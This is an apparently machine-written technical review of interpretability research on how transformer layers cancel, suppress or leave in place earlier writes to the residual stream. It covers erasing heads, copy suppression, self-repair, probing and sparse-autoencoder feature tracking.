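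The researchers propose a different explanation, which they call propose-and-reject. One layer writes several candidate features, and the next uses attention to gather more context and removes the ones that don't fit it. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million". This would explain why the correction is selective, why it increases with context, and why both attention and MLPs take part.

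Patrawala and colleagues did not test the hypothesis. No experiment identifies the candidate features or checks whether the erased ones are wrong for the context. The hypothesis also does not explain the positive cosines after the previous layer's write is removed, since the next layer then has no candidates from that write to erase.

At least two other accounts fit much of the evidence. A layer could move information to a new direction, as in the Jacobian example. Layers could also revise the same estimate repeatedly, with one overshooting and the next correcting it. Writes two layers apart would then tend to agree, which is compatible with the finding that non-adjacent writes are orthogonal or positively correlated. Propose-and-reject involves erasure, moving information preserves it, and repeated revision overwrites a single variable. None of the three accounts requires a different variable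 to occupy the space.

### Implications for sparse autoencoders and steering

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an internal vector into a small number of feature directions, which researchers then try to label. A single-layer autoencoder cannot distinguish features that the next layer will remove from features that will last. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this as one reason feature labels are often imprecise. They cite Anthropic research in which a language model rated more than half of the active features as irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text.

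The effect seems too small to explain most of those mismatches. If 16 layers have written orthogonal vectors of equal length, the newest write accounts for about 6% of the stream's squared length. Only this write has not yet passed through the layer that follows it, and that layer would remove just part of it. The effect would be larger for an autoencoder trained on a single layer's write rather than on the whole stream.

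Corrections could also make it harder to steer a model, which means adding a feature vector to the stream to change the model's behavior. If the eigenvalue along that vector is −1, the next layer cancels a small addition almost completely. Larger additions could still partly remain in the stream, because the opposition started to weaken once the researchers amplified the previous write beyond two or three times its normal size. This could help explain why effective steering has needed up to ten times a feature's highest natural value. Patrawala and colleagues propose steering along directions that the next layer does not oppose, but they have not tested this.

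The paper also connects its findings to transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. A transcoder can represent a correction as a response to what the layer reads, and one that spans several layers can represent a write and its later removal. This may partly explain why transcoders yield more interpretable features than sparse autoencoders, although the paper does not compare the two methods on corrected and uncorrected features.

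## Patching experiments on attention heads that cancel or suppress earlier writes

Negative cosines between layers suggest that later components cancel earlier writes, but a layer average can't show which component cancels which write. Patching experiments can, because they change one write and measure how the output of a particular later head changes. Researchers have studied two cases in detail. In a four-layer model, several heads remove the output of an earlier head. In GPT-2 Small, a head lowers the score of a word the model is about to repeat.

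### Six heads that erase another head's output

Janiak and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a model that Neel Nanda trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. It has four layers of eight attention heads and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so L0H2 is the third head in the first layer.

The researchers ran the model on 300 samples of its training data and tracked how much of each component's output remained in the stream at each depth. The projection ratio of the stream onto the output of head L0H2 rose to about 1 when the head wrote, stayed there through the end of layer 1, and fell to 0.12 in the attention sublayer of layer 2.

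Six of that sublayer's eight heads caused the drop. Their combined writes had a median projection ratio of −0.907 onto L0H2's output, which means they typically removed about 90.7% of it. In a quarter of cases they removed less than 70%, and in another quarter they overshot by at least 13%, leaving a component in the opposite direction. Fixed weights reading a normalized stream would produce errors like these, but variation in attention could also produce them.

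To test whether the six heads respond to L0H2, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the heads' value inputs, the vectors that an attention head copies from, and left their attention weights unchanged. This raised the projection ratio after the sublayer from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path.

The six heads therefore read what L0H2 wrote and write its negative, as strict erasure requires. In the patched run, the ratio still fell somewhat after layer 2, so later components seem to remove part of L0H2's output as well.

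### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a common way to estimate how much a component contributes to a prediction. The final stream is the sum of all writes, the final normalization divides that sum by a single number, and the unembedding matrix is linear. Each logit is therefore a sum of one term per component, plus a constant, and DLA uses a component's term as the estimate of its contribution.

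Direct logit attribution doesn't account for what happens between a write and the output. If a later head cancels the write, the method assigns large contributions of opposite sign to the write and the later head, even though together they barely affect the prediction.

Janiak and colleagues measured this in GELU-4L on 30 text samples. At every position, they used DLA to calculate L0H2's contribution to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens. They did the same for the six erasing heads, counting only the part of their output that came from L0H2. The two sets of contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.61. For each logit of difference attributed to L0H2, the erasing heads typically contributed about 0.61 in the opposite direction, leaving 0.39.

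The researchers then looked for prompts on which DLA would give a wrong answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model ranks "bottom" first and "top" second, with a logit difference of 1.07. According to DLA, L0H2 increases this difference, which would suggest that the head detects the sentence's contrast between two places.

If so, the head should stop favoring "bottom" when the sentence is removed from its input. The researchers replaced L0H2's input with 300 different passages of unrelated text of the same length, and its DLA score still favored "bottom" by about the same amount. They repeated the test on four other heads, each with the highest DLA score on one of the prompts, and those scores changed sharply. L0H2 thus writes in the direction of "bottom" whatever the text is about, and its DLA score gives no information about how the model completed the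 sentence.

Three other prompts gave the same result. The most likely next token was "State" after "I went to university at Michigan", a double underscore after the start of a Python method, and "Church" after "Seventh-day Adventist". The researchers chose these tokens because their unembedding directions line up with L0H2's output, so the examples show that DLA can fail but not how often. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking DLA against activation patching.

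The cupboard test also raises the question of whether the erased output depends on the text. If L0H2 writes nearly the same thing for any text, at least in these directions, much of its output may be a constant vector, which is easy for an attention head to remove. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so if a vector is present at every position, the head reads it at full strength wherever it attends. To remove something specific to one position, the head would have to attend to that position. Setting L0H2's output to zero in the value inputs removes both the constant and anything that depends on the text, so the patching experiment doesn't distinguish them. Replacing the output with its average would distinguish them, because it keeps the constant and removes only the part that varies with the text.

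If the constant part dominates, the six heads mostly cancel a fixed offset, much as late layers cancel massive activations. We could then infer little from the erasure about what happens to information the model no longer uses.

Janiak and colleagues note that they studied one head in one model. Their definition of erasure requires other components to use the write before it is removed, but they did not identify any that do. They also did not test whether later writes occupy the cleared directions, as the memory-management conjecture requires. Only three sublayers follow the erasure, so there would be little opportunity to reuse the space.

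### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

Head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, the copy-suppression head from the "love and war" example, also writes against what earlier components wrote, but it works differently. McDougall and colleagues break its behavior into three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that the next token will be one that has already appeared. In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", they predict another "Adobe".
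2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "Adobe".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "Adobe", which leaves more probability for the correct word, "passwords".

The researchers checked the last two steps in the head's weights. For the second step, they gave the head a query that represented a confident prediction of one token. In 95.7% of cases, the head's highest attention score went to that token. For the third step, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to a given token. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

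They then measured how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's write that lowers that token's logit, and only if the token was among the 5% the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced everything else with averages. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most.

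The 76.9% depends on the choice of measure. The reduced head reproduces 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% if increases and decreases in loss do not cancel out. The restrictions on what a head writes or where it attends also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a high score is not unique to copy suppression, although L10H7 scored highest.

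The predicted token alone also does not determine where the head attends. When the researchers calculated the head's attention using only the direction of each token's unembedding vector, they recovered 25% of its effect. This rose to 61% after they grouped related words and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

There is less evidence from other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the researchers repeated the attention test on every head. The two heads with the strongest results were among the three that write most strongly against the correct answer in a name-prediction task. The researchers also found weaker instances of copy suppression in the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained without dropout and with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Copy suppression therefore doesn't depend on dropout or on a shared embedding matrix. The researchers say they don't understand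 how it works in these other models.

### Heads that write against the correct name

L10H7 had already puzzled researchers because it seemed to make GPT-2 Small worse at a simple task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the name that occurs once, "Mary". The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of cases, with an average difference of 3.56.

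"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching, which replaces a component's output only along chosen routes through the model. To find the heads that affect the answer directly, the paper replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with the one it makes when the model reads a sentence containing three unrelated names. For three heads, which the paper calls name movers, this sharply reduced the correct name's lead. These heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output.

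For L10H7 and L11H10, the replacement increased the lead. The researchers call them negative name movers because they attend to names as name movers do, but write in the opposite direction. To test this in general, they reversed the sign of each head's output and checked whether the name it attended to then ranked among the top five predictions. It did 98% of the time for the negative heads and 12% for an average head. The researchers speculated that these heads help the model hedge, since a confident mistake incurs a high loss in training.

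Copy suppression explains why the heads lower the logit of the right answer. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared in the sentence, so L10H7 lowers its logit as it would for a mistaken "Adobe". The heads do this even when the repetition is correct, as it is here, but the effect is too small to change the model's first choice. McDougall and colleagues also found that L10H7 reduces the model's overconfidence more than any other head, which fits the hedging idea, though they note that this could be a side effect.

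### Compensation after a component is removed

Negative heads help explain self-repair. When researchers ablate a component, by deleting its output or replacing it with something uninformative, later components often make up for part of the loss.

A suppressing head compensates for an ablated head without any special backup mechanism. If a name mover no longer predicts "Mary", L10H7 has less to suppress and stops subtracting from that name's score. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured the response of every later head. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it and copy it themselves when the name movers are not.

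Suppressing heads also compensate for each other. If researchers remove L10H7, L11H10 in the next layer lowers a token's score more, because L10H7 has not already lowered it.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in a larger model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a person plays, and ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer's logit. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which rules out an earlier suggestion that dropout causes self-repair.

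A toy example in the paper shows that the two responses leave the model in different states. Suppose a component writes x, a later one writes f, and the output is x + f. If f is always −x, the output is 0 with or without the first component. If f is 0 when x has its normal value u but becomes u when x is missing, the output is always u. Ablating the first component does not change the output in either case, because the later component cancels x in the first case and replaces it in the second.

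Although McGrath and colleagues describe the late MLPs as performing erasure or memory management, they measured only the logit of the model's most likely token. Their result shows that the MLPs lower this logit by an amount that depends on earlier attention, but not that they remove a stored variable.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the experiments to ordinary text and individual heads, in models including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. It defines self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

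Part of the compensation comes from normalization rather than from any component. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and all the remaining logits grow. If S is the scale before ablation and S′ the scale after it, then with every later component held fixed

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δhead

where Δhead is the change in the head's own contribution. For illustration, suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the scale falls so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the stream's scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization compensates for around 30% of a head's contribution on average, but treat this as a rough figure.

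They also looked for the components that cause the compensation. In their example, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the final MLP and examined the neuron that compensated most on each token. Usually, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of a head's contribution. The neurons differed between prompts, so the model does not seem to have one general-purpose erasure neuron.

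Rushing and Nanda favor an explanation they call speculative, in which the stream holds a draft of the prediction and many layers act to reduce its remaining error. A layer would then write against an overconfident draft and stop once the overconfidence is gone. This would produce opposing writes and self-repair even in a model with no need to save space. It could also contribute to the opposition between adjacent layers that Patrawala and colleagues measured.

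### When suppression appears in training

McDougall and colleagues suggested that suppressing heads might form to correct heads that learn to copy words too readily. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) provide evidence that copying heads form first in three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They tested the models on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John at many points during training.

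Early in training, all three models preferred the wrong name for a time. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name in only 32% of prompts, although its predictions on ordinary text were still improving. The researchers traced part of the error to heads that copied the repeated name. When the researchers replaced the name that these heads read, the heads promoted the new name instead. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages improved the correct name's position by 0.80 logits.

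In the fully trained model, another head lowers the repeated name's score. At the low point, this head placed less than 1% of its attention on that name and hardly affected its score. Its attention to the name and its effect on the score both grew as the model recovered. The researchers transplanted the head's final weights into the early model. Across the three models, transplanting the corresponding head recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement in the correct name's lead by the end of training.

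Copying therefore came before suppression, and the suppressing head accounts for much of the correction. However, these heads suppress the repeated name, whereas GPT-2 Small's negative heads suppress the correct one. They attend to the repeated name, but the experiments do not show that they do so because the model is about to predict it, so they may not be copy-suppression heads.

A token's score can also fall without a suppressing write. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?", mainly in Gemma 3 12B. When the model switched from "Madrid" to another city, some middle-layer heads attended less to "Spain" and so retrieved less support for "Madrid". Restoring what those heads had read from "Spain" shifted the model's preference back towards "Madrid".

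Yoon and colleagues call this fall in the token's score suppression, but the score falls because the heads' writes raise it less, and no later component needs to cancel anything. To show that a head suppresses a token, researchers therefore have to measure what the head writes, not just the fall in the score.

### Separating suppression from erasure

A later write can correct a logit (suppression) without removing a stored vector (erasure), or the reverse, because an earlier write usually contains more than the part that affects a single logit.

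Suppose an early head writes (2, 3). The first coordinate is the logit of "Mary", and the second holds information that later heads can read but that does not affect her logit. The table shows three possible responses by a later component:

| Later write | Change in the logit of "Mary" | What remains of the early write | Projection ratio of later write onto early write |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | −2 | (0, 3) | −0.31 |
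| (0, −3) | 0 | (2, 0) | −0.69 |
| (−2, −3) | −2 | (0, 0) | −1 |

The write (−2, 0) suppresses "Mary" and leaves the other information in place. The write (0, −3) erases the other information without changing the logit for "Mary", so a researcher who measures only that logit would miss the erasure. The write (−2, −3) suppresses "Mary" and erases the other information.

In GPT-2 Small, suppression seems to leave some of the earlier information readable. McDougall and colleagues edited the input to the backup heads, removing the direction that sets the correct name's logit from the output of the name movers and L10H7. Most backup heads behaved almost as before, so the signal that controls them lies mainly in other directions. A head that canceled the name movers' entire effect on the logit would leave this signal intact.

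One write can still do both jobs if the stored variable is the prediction itself. When L10H7 lowers the score of "Mary", it also weakens the record of what the model is currently predicting, and L11H10 uses that record to set how strongly it suppresses "Mary". This path accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss, meaning its effect through later components. But L10H7 mostly affects the output directly. It also writes in the second-to-last layer, so little computation remains that could use any space it clears.

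The most direct measurement would split the early write into the part that affects the token's logit and the part at right angles to it, then compute a projection ratio for each. Neither study reports this split. A head that only suppresses the token would have a negative ratio for the first part and a ratio near zero for the second, while a head that erases the whole write would have a ratio near −1 for both.

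Patching attention heads could also show how the earlier write controls the later one. In GELU-4L, the erasing heads copy the original write from their value inputs, so the negative write disappears when researchers remove the original from those inputs. In copy suppression, the prediction acts through the query, the input that directs the head's attention. Removing the prediction from the query alone should therefore weaken suppression, but removing it from the value input at the current position should have little effect.

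A simpler test would be to make an early component predict a name that does not appear in the text. A head that reads and subtracts the prediction could still cancel it, but a copy-suppression head would have no earlier occurrence of the name to attend to, so it should leave most of the prediction in place.

MLPs have no separate query and value inputs, so researchers would have to study them using the split projection ratio and interventions that vary the earlier write. The studies of late MLPs and compensating neurons measured only effects on logits. Those components clearly suppress predictions, but no one has tested whether they also remove anything that a later layer could have used.

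## Tests of whether later layers still use old writes

An old write can stay in the residual stream long after components stop using it. Researchers test for this by deleting the write partway through the model to see whether the prediction changes, or by checking whether a probe (a small classifier trained on the stream) or a sparse autoencoder can still recover the information from deeper layers.

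### What deleting an old write can show

If deleting an old write leaves the prediction unchanged, the write was probably dead data, a value left in place after its last use. If the prediction changes, the write was probably still live, meaning that a later component or the final readout depended on it. Neither result shows that the model has reused the space the write occupied.

Both inferences assume that the write is still in the stream. Suppose a researcher subtracts the bracket count from the first example, (3, 0), late in the model:

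| What had happened to the bracket count | Stream before deletion | Stream after deletion | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later head still needs it | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | Changes |
| No later component reads it | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | Stays about the same |
| An earlier layer erased it | (0, 4) | (−3, 4) | Changes if a later component reads the first coordinate |
| An earlier layer replaced it with an indentation of 2 | (2, 4) | (−1, 4) | Changes if a later component uses the indentation |

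In the last two rows, the researcher subtracts a value that is already gone, which leaves a negative copy of it. The prediction can then change even though the model no longer used the count. Measuring the projection ratio just before the deletion would reveal these cases.

Deleting a write that the model normally uses can leave the prediction unchanged, because later layers can compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair. Deletion also changes the stream's norm, so after normalization every other write reaches later sublayers at a slightly different size.

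### Hiding old writes from later layers

One of the researchers who found exponential norm growth in GPT-2 XL asked how many layers back a layer needs outputs from. In his example, the stream's norm starts at 100 and grows by 5% per layer, and an early MLP writes a vector of norm 5. After 30 layers the norm is about 432, so the write has fallen from 5% of it to about 1.2%. If newer features overshadow old ones, as *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* proposes, removing such a write from a late layer's input should do little harm.

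He defined a model's effective layer horizon as the smallest k such that restricting each layer to the outputs of the previous k layers does not noticeably change the model's output or abilities. With a horizon of 1, every computation would have to pass through every layer. If a component near the end reads the earliest writes directly, the horizon equals the model's depth.

Another researcher ran the experiment by changing what each sublayer reads. GPT-2 small seemed too small to have a horizon. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the loss was nearly 9 at the shortest horizon and fell smoothly towards its normal value of 3.14 as the horizon lengthened, with most of the improvement between 10 and 25 layers. The importance of earlier layers seemed to decay roughly exponentially with distance, as expected from dilution.

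However, a longer horizon lowers the loss both by hiding less from each layer and by restricting fewer layers. A layer with fewer than k layers before it still reads the whole stream, so at a horizon of 25 the restriction affects only the last 23 layers. One remedy is to test horizons of up to 20 only on layers 20 and above, but this gives no information about earlier layers.

Some of the damage at short horizons may come from missing constants rather than missing information about the text. A short horizon hides the early writes that build the large norm at GPT-2 XL's first token, and Llama 2 7B could not predict text without its similar massive activations. A short horizon can also hide a write but keep a later write that cancels it, which leaves a negative copy of the hidden write, as in the table.

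Late layers may still use old information even if the horizon is short. A middle layer can read an early value and write it again, in which case late layers need the newer copy but no longer need the original.

The weights of trained models suggest that some heads read directly from much earlier ones. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compared what every component writes with what every later component reads in seven GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia models. The comparison uses a coupling coefficient,

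C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖‖W‖)

where W is the writer's weight matrix, R is the reader's, and the norms are Frobenius norms. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine between the first neuron's output weights and the second's input weights. Strong couplings between heads often spanned many layers.

These couplings indicate where a later head could read an earlier head's write, but they don't measure whether it does. C also ignores dilution, so a late head can be strongly coupled to an early one whose write is by then a tiny share of the stream. Wang also found many pairs of heads that couple less than chance would predict. In Pythia, these avoidant pairs developed later in training than the strongly coupled ones. Avoidance could be an alternative to erasure, since a head that doesn't read a direction is unaffected by an old value left there.

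A write can also go unused by later layers but still be used by the final readout. This may be true of many late writes in Llama 3.1 70B, where Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model affected later layers less than skipping one in the first half.

### Dead data in sorting models

The clearest example of dead data comes from the small models in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They have two layers with one attention head each and learn to sort distinct integers in increasing order. The researchers trained 40 models with different list lengths, vocabulary sizes and random seeds. In 17 of them, which the paper calls two-stage models, removing the second attention sublayer lowered accuracy below 90%.

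In a two-stage model, the first head looks for the next number in the list, and the first MLP processes what it finds. The second head can then use the result to search a narrower range. To test whether the first head's output still matters after the MLP has read it, the researchers deleted it from the stream at that point, so the second layer and the final readout never received it directly.

On 500 random lists per model, the most likely token stayed the same at no less than 98.5% of output positions in all 17 models, averaging 99.9%. The first head's output was therefore almost entirely unused after the MLP had read it.

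The researchers also tested the first MLP's output. They left it in place for the second attention sublayer and second MLP, then subtracted it just before the final normalization and prediction. In 12 of the 17 models, at least 91% of the predicted tokens stayed the same, with a mean of 97.6%. In the other five, only 2% to 47% did, so the final readout still depended on this write. All five had a vocabulary of 512 or 1,024 numbers, the two largest sizes tested. Models trained on the same task can therefore differ in how late in the network they still use a write.

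The intact models appear to leave variables in place after using them, as Tracr does, although the paper describes the 12 models as discarding each of these outputs after use. Confirming this would require projection ratios, because deleting an output that the model had already canceled would also be harmless if no later component read that direction.

The 12 models also may not tolerate both deletions at once. When the researchers removed the MLP's output before the readout, they left the first head's output in the stream. Their measure also counts only changes in the most likely token, so the probabilities could have shifted more than the results suggest.

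Predictions are nearly the same with or without the first head's output, so training puts little pressure on the model to erase it. The final stream in these models is the sum of the embedding and only four writes. A large language model adds many more vectors to each stream, so leaving old values in place could cause more interference.

### When token identity becomes unreadable

The embedding is the first vector written to the residual stream, and it identifies the current token. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, tested how many layers later that identity can still be read. They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of general text to predict the current token and its neighbors from each layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

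At the last token of a familiar name, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes could at first recover both tokens from the stream at "Wars", but soon could not. Accuracy also dropped at the last token of words that the model splits into pieces, such as "northeastern", but not at other positions. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. They propose that early layers combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word or name and may overwrite the individual tokens in the process.

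They then scored text sequences by how much the probes' confidence fell between layers 1 and 9. In Wikipedia articles, multi-token words or names made up 44.9% of the sequences this method picked out for Llama 2 7B, but only 5% for Llama 3 8B. They note that Llama 3's larger vocabulary already contains more whole words, and that many of the sequences picked out for it were longer expressions. They tested only Llama models, and only names the models had already learned.

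The experiments show that the token becomes harder for probes to read, but they do not identify any component that subtracts its vector. A representation of "Star Wars" still implies that the last token was "Wars". A probe could recover "Wars" from this representation only if it had learned which token ends each name, which is unlikely for a linear probe trained mostly on other tokens. The token's vector could also still be in the stream, hidden by larger writes in overlapping directions.

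In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify tokens in ordinary text, with one probe at each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. The probes were most accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle. Their accuracy partly recovered in later layers before falling again near the end.

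This recovery is evidence that the middle layers had not deleted the token's identity. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the earlier ones contain no information about the current token beyond what the preceding text makes predictable. Later layers must therefore get the rest from the stream at the token's own position. Probes fail in the middle layers because the information there has become hard to read linearly.

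### Why exact recovery is too weak a test of memory

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under common assumptions about initialization and training, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same final vector at the last token. The researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no two identical vectors.

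Nikolaou and colleagues also developed a method to recover a prompt from one layer's stream vectors at all positions. It tries candidate tokens for the first position, runs each through the model, and keeps the one whose vector matches, then does the same for each later position. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. They conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still present.

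Information can be exactly recoverable even after a head has erased almost all of it. If a head removes all but a millionth of a stored bracket count, different counts still leave different vectors. A researcher could distinguish them with precise enough arithmetic, but later components could hardly use a difference that small among all the other writes.

The recovery method can also run the whole model on thousands of candidates, which a layer cannot do. The recovery problem has a single correct answer, but that answer is hard to compute efficiently (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). A value can therefore be recoverable in principle even if the model cannot use it.

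### Following features from layer to layer

Sparse autoencoders let researchers follow many features at once. Researchers usually train a separate dictionary of features for each layer, so they have to match each layer's features to the next layer's. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small by recording when each feature was active over 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passed through if its activity correlated at 0.95 or above with that of some feature in the next layer.

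Some features persisted for several layers, including one that responds to words about panic, which had a close match at every step from layer 0 to layer 5. But by this standard, more than half of all features disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers. The researchers suggested that early layers might build up features for later use, and that the model drops them from the stream after using them.

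The researchers checked whether these features were still present but missing from the next layer's dictionary. If so, the features should appear in the part of the next layer's residual stream that this dictionary fails to reconstruct. The researchers found no sign of this and concluded that the features no longer existed downstream, possibly because they had split or merged.

That test would miss a feature that the next dictionary reconstructs by combining several of its own entries, because the old vector would still be in the stream but not in the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Mass deletion is also hard to reconcile with other measurements of GPT-2, in which the norm keeps growing and the writes of adjacent layers do not, on average, oppose each other.

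*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared features from the same dictionaries by decoder cosine, the cosine between the directions that two features stand for. With a threshold of 0.3, 86.8% of GPT-2 small's features in layer 0 had no close match in layer 1. Only 16% of the features in layer 1 lacked a match in layer 2, and in later layers 60% to 70% persisted. The largest break by cosine is therefore between layers 0 and 1, whereas features matched by correlation disappear most often in late layers, and neither result measures the rate of erasure.

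Decoder cosine can also miss a causal connection between features. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) examined sets of three features: one in the stream before a layer, one in the write of that layer's MLP, and one in the stream after the layer. They removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the later feature's activity changed by at least two standard deviations.

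Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, 38,125 combinations had strong effects. In 88.0% of these, neither the earlier stream feature nor the MLP feature had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the later feature. Even with a threshold of 0.4, cosine matching would have missed 62.1%. High cosines were still informative, since removing an MLP feature strongly affected the later feature in 70.2% of cases where their cosine was at least 0.7.

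The evidence from a larger model is weaker. In Gemma 3 4B, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked combinations between two layers, and both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of those with strong effects. The main experiment also removed the MLP feature and left the earlier stream feature in place. In a smaller test on Pythia, they removed the stream feature instead, and the MLP feature responded strongly in 91.9% of the selected pairs. An old feature can therefore help produce a new one that points in a quite different direction, and a researcher who matches features by cosine would conclude that the old feature disappeared and an unrelated one appeared.

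The bracket example shows how a dictionary feature can switch off without erasure. Suppose the feature for the count is active only when the first coordinate of the normalized stream exceeds 0.1. At (3, 4) that coordinate is 0.6, so the feature is active. If later writes bring the stream to (3, 40), the normalized coordinate falls to 0.07 and the feature switches off, although the first coordinate of the unnormalized stream is still 3.

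*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need to match features between layers by training one dictionary on the streams from all layers. Each feature then has the same direction at every depth, but it can still switch off because of dilution or because the model has moved the information to another direction.

Deleting features at different depths tests more directly whether later layers use them. Cho and colleagues deleted features that respond to a single word or its variants in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama models. Deletion significantly lowered the word's logit in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and dictionary. Deletion in early layers acted by disrupting the layers that followed, while deletion in late layers changed the output directly.

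However, the size of the lasting effect depended on the type of dictionary the feature came from, and the researchers report such differences even within the same base model. With LlamaScope dictionaries, the word returned to near its original rank among the predictions in 96% to 98% of cases, whereas features from GemmaScope dictionaries were harder to replace. Whether a feature seems to be still in use or redundant can therefore depend on how researchers divided the stream into features.

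## Training experiments that change how the residual stream accumulates

Researchers can change the residual connection before training instead of deleting writes from a finished model. If norm growth or leftover old values make predictions worse, a model trained without them should reach a lower loss. Some altered models limit norm growth, while others let each layer select from earlier writes or replace a stored value.

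### Smaller writes and larger writes

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats norm growth as a reason that late layers contribute little. Its remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalized input of layer l by √l:

x ← x + f(Norm(x)/√l)

If a layer's output is proportional to its input, scaling down the input shrinks the layer's write by the same factor. Suppose 48 layers would otherwise add independent writes of length 1. With the scaling, the squared norm of their sum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/48, or about 4.5, instead of 48. At the start of training, layer 48's writes are only a seventh as long as layer 1's, so the rule gives earlier writes more weight relative to later ones.

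Training can reverse LayerNorm Scaling, since the gain of a normalization layer can multiply its output by √l. *LayerRoPE* reports that the learned gains largely undo the scaling. The scaling therefore changes where training starts more than what the model can compute.

LayerNorm Scaling still helped when *LayerRoPE* compared Llama-style models with the learning rate tuned for each method. At 1.3 billion parameters, the scaling lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 21.0 to 16.7 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. But in a separate test on very narrow models, the method, which is meant to make deep models work, gave worse results beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256.

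The design that *LayerRoPE* itself proposes makes the norm grow faster. It applies one gain to what a sublayer reads and another to what it writes:

x ← x + g_out ⊙ f(g_in ⊙ Norm(x))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. All layers share the same underlying gain vectors, and a few learned numbers scale and rotate these vectors according to depth. Training reduced what the sublayers read and enlarged what they wrote. At 1.3 billion parameters, the final stream had 4 times the variance of an ordinary pre-norm model and 14 times that of one with LayerNorm Scaling. The stream was therefore about twice as long as the ordinary one, while LayerNorm Scaling made it about half as long.

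Both designs beat the ordinary model. The one with the longer stream did best, with a LAMBADA perplexity of 14.0, and it matched the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less training compute. A large norm is therefore unlikely to be harmful in itself.

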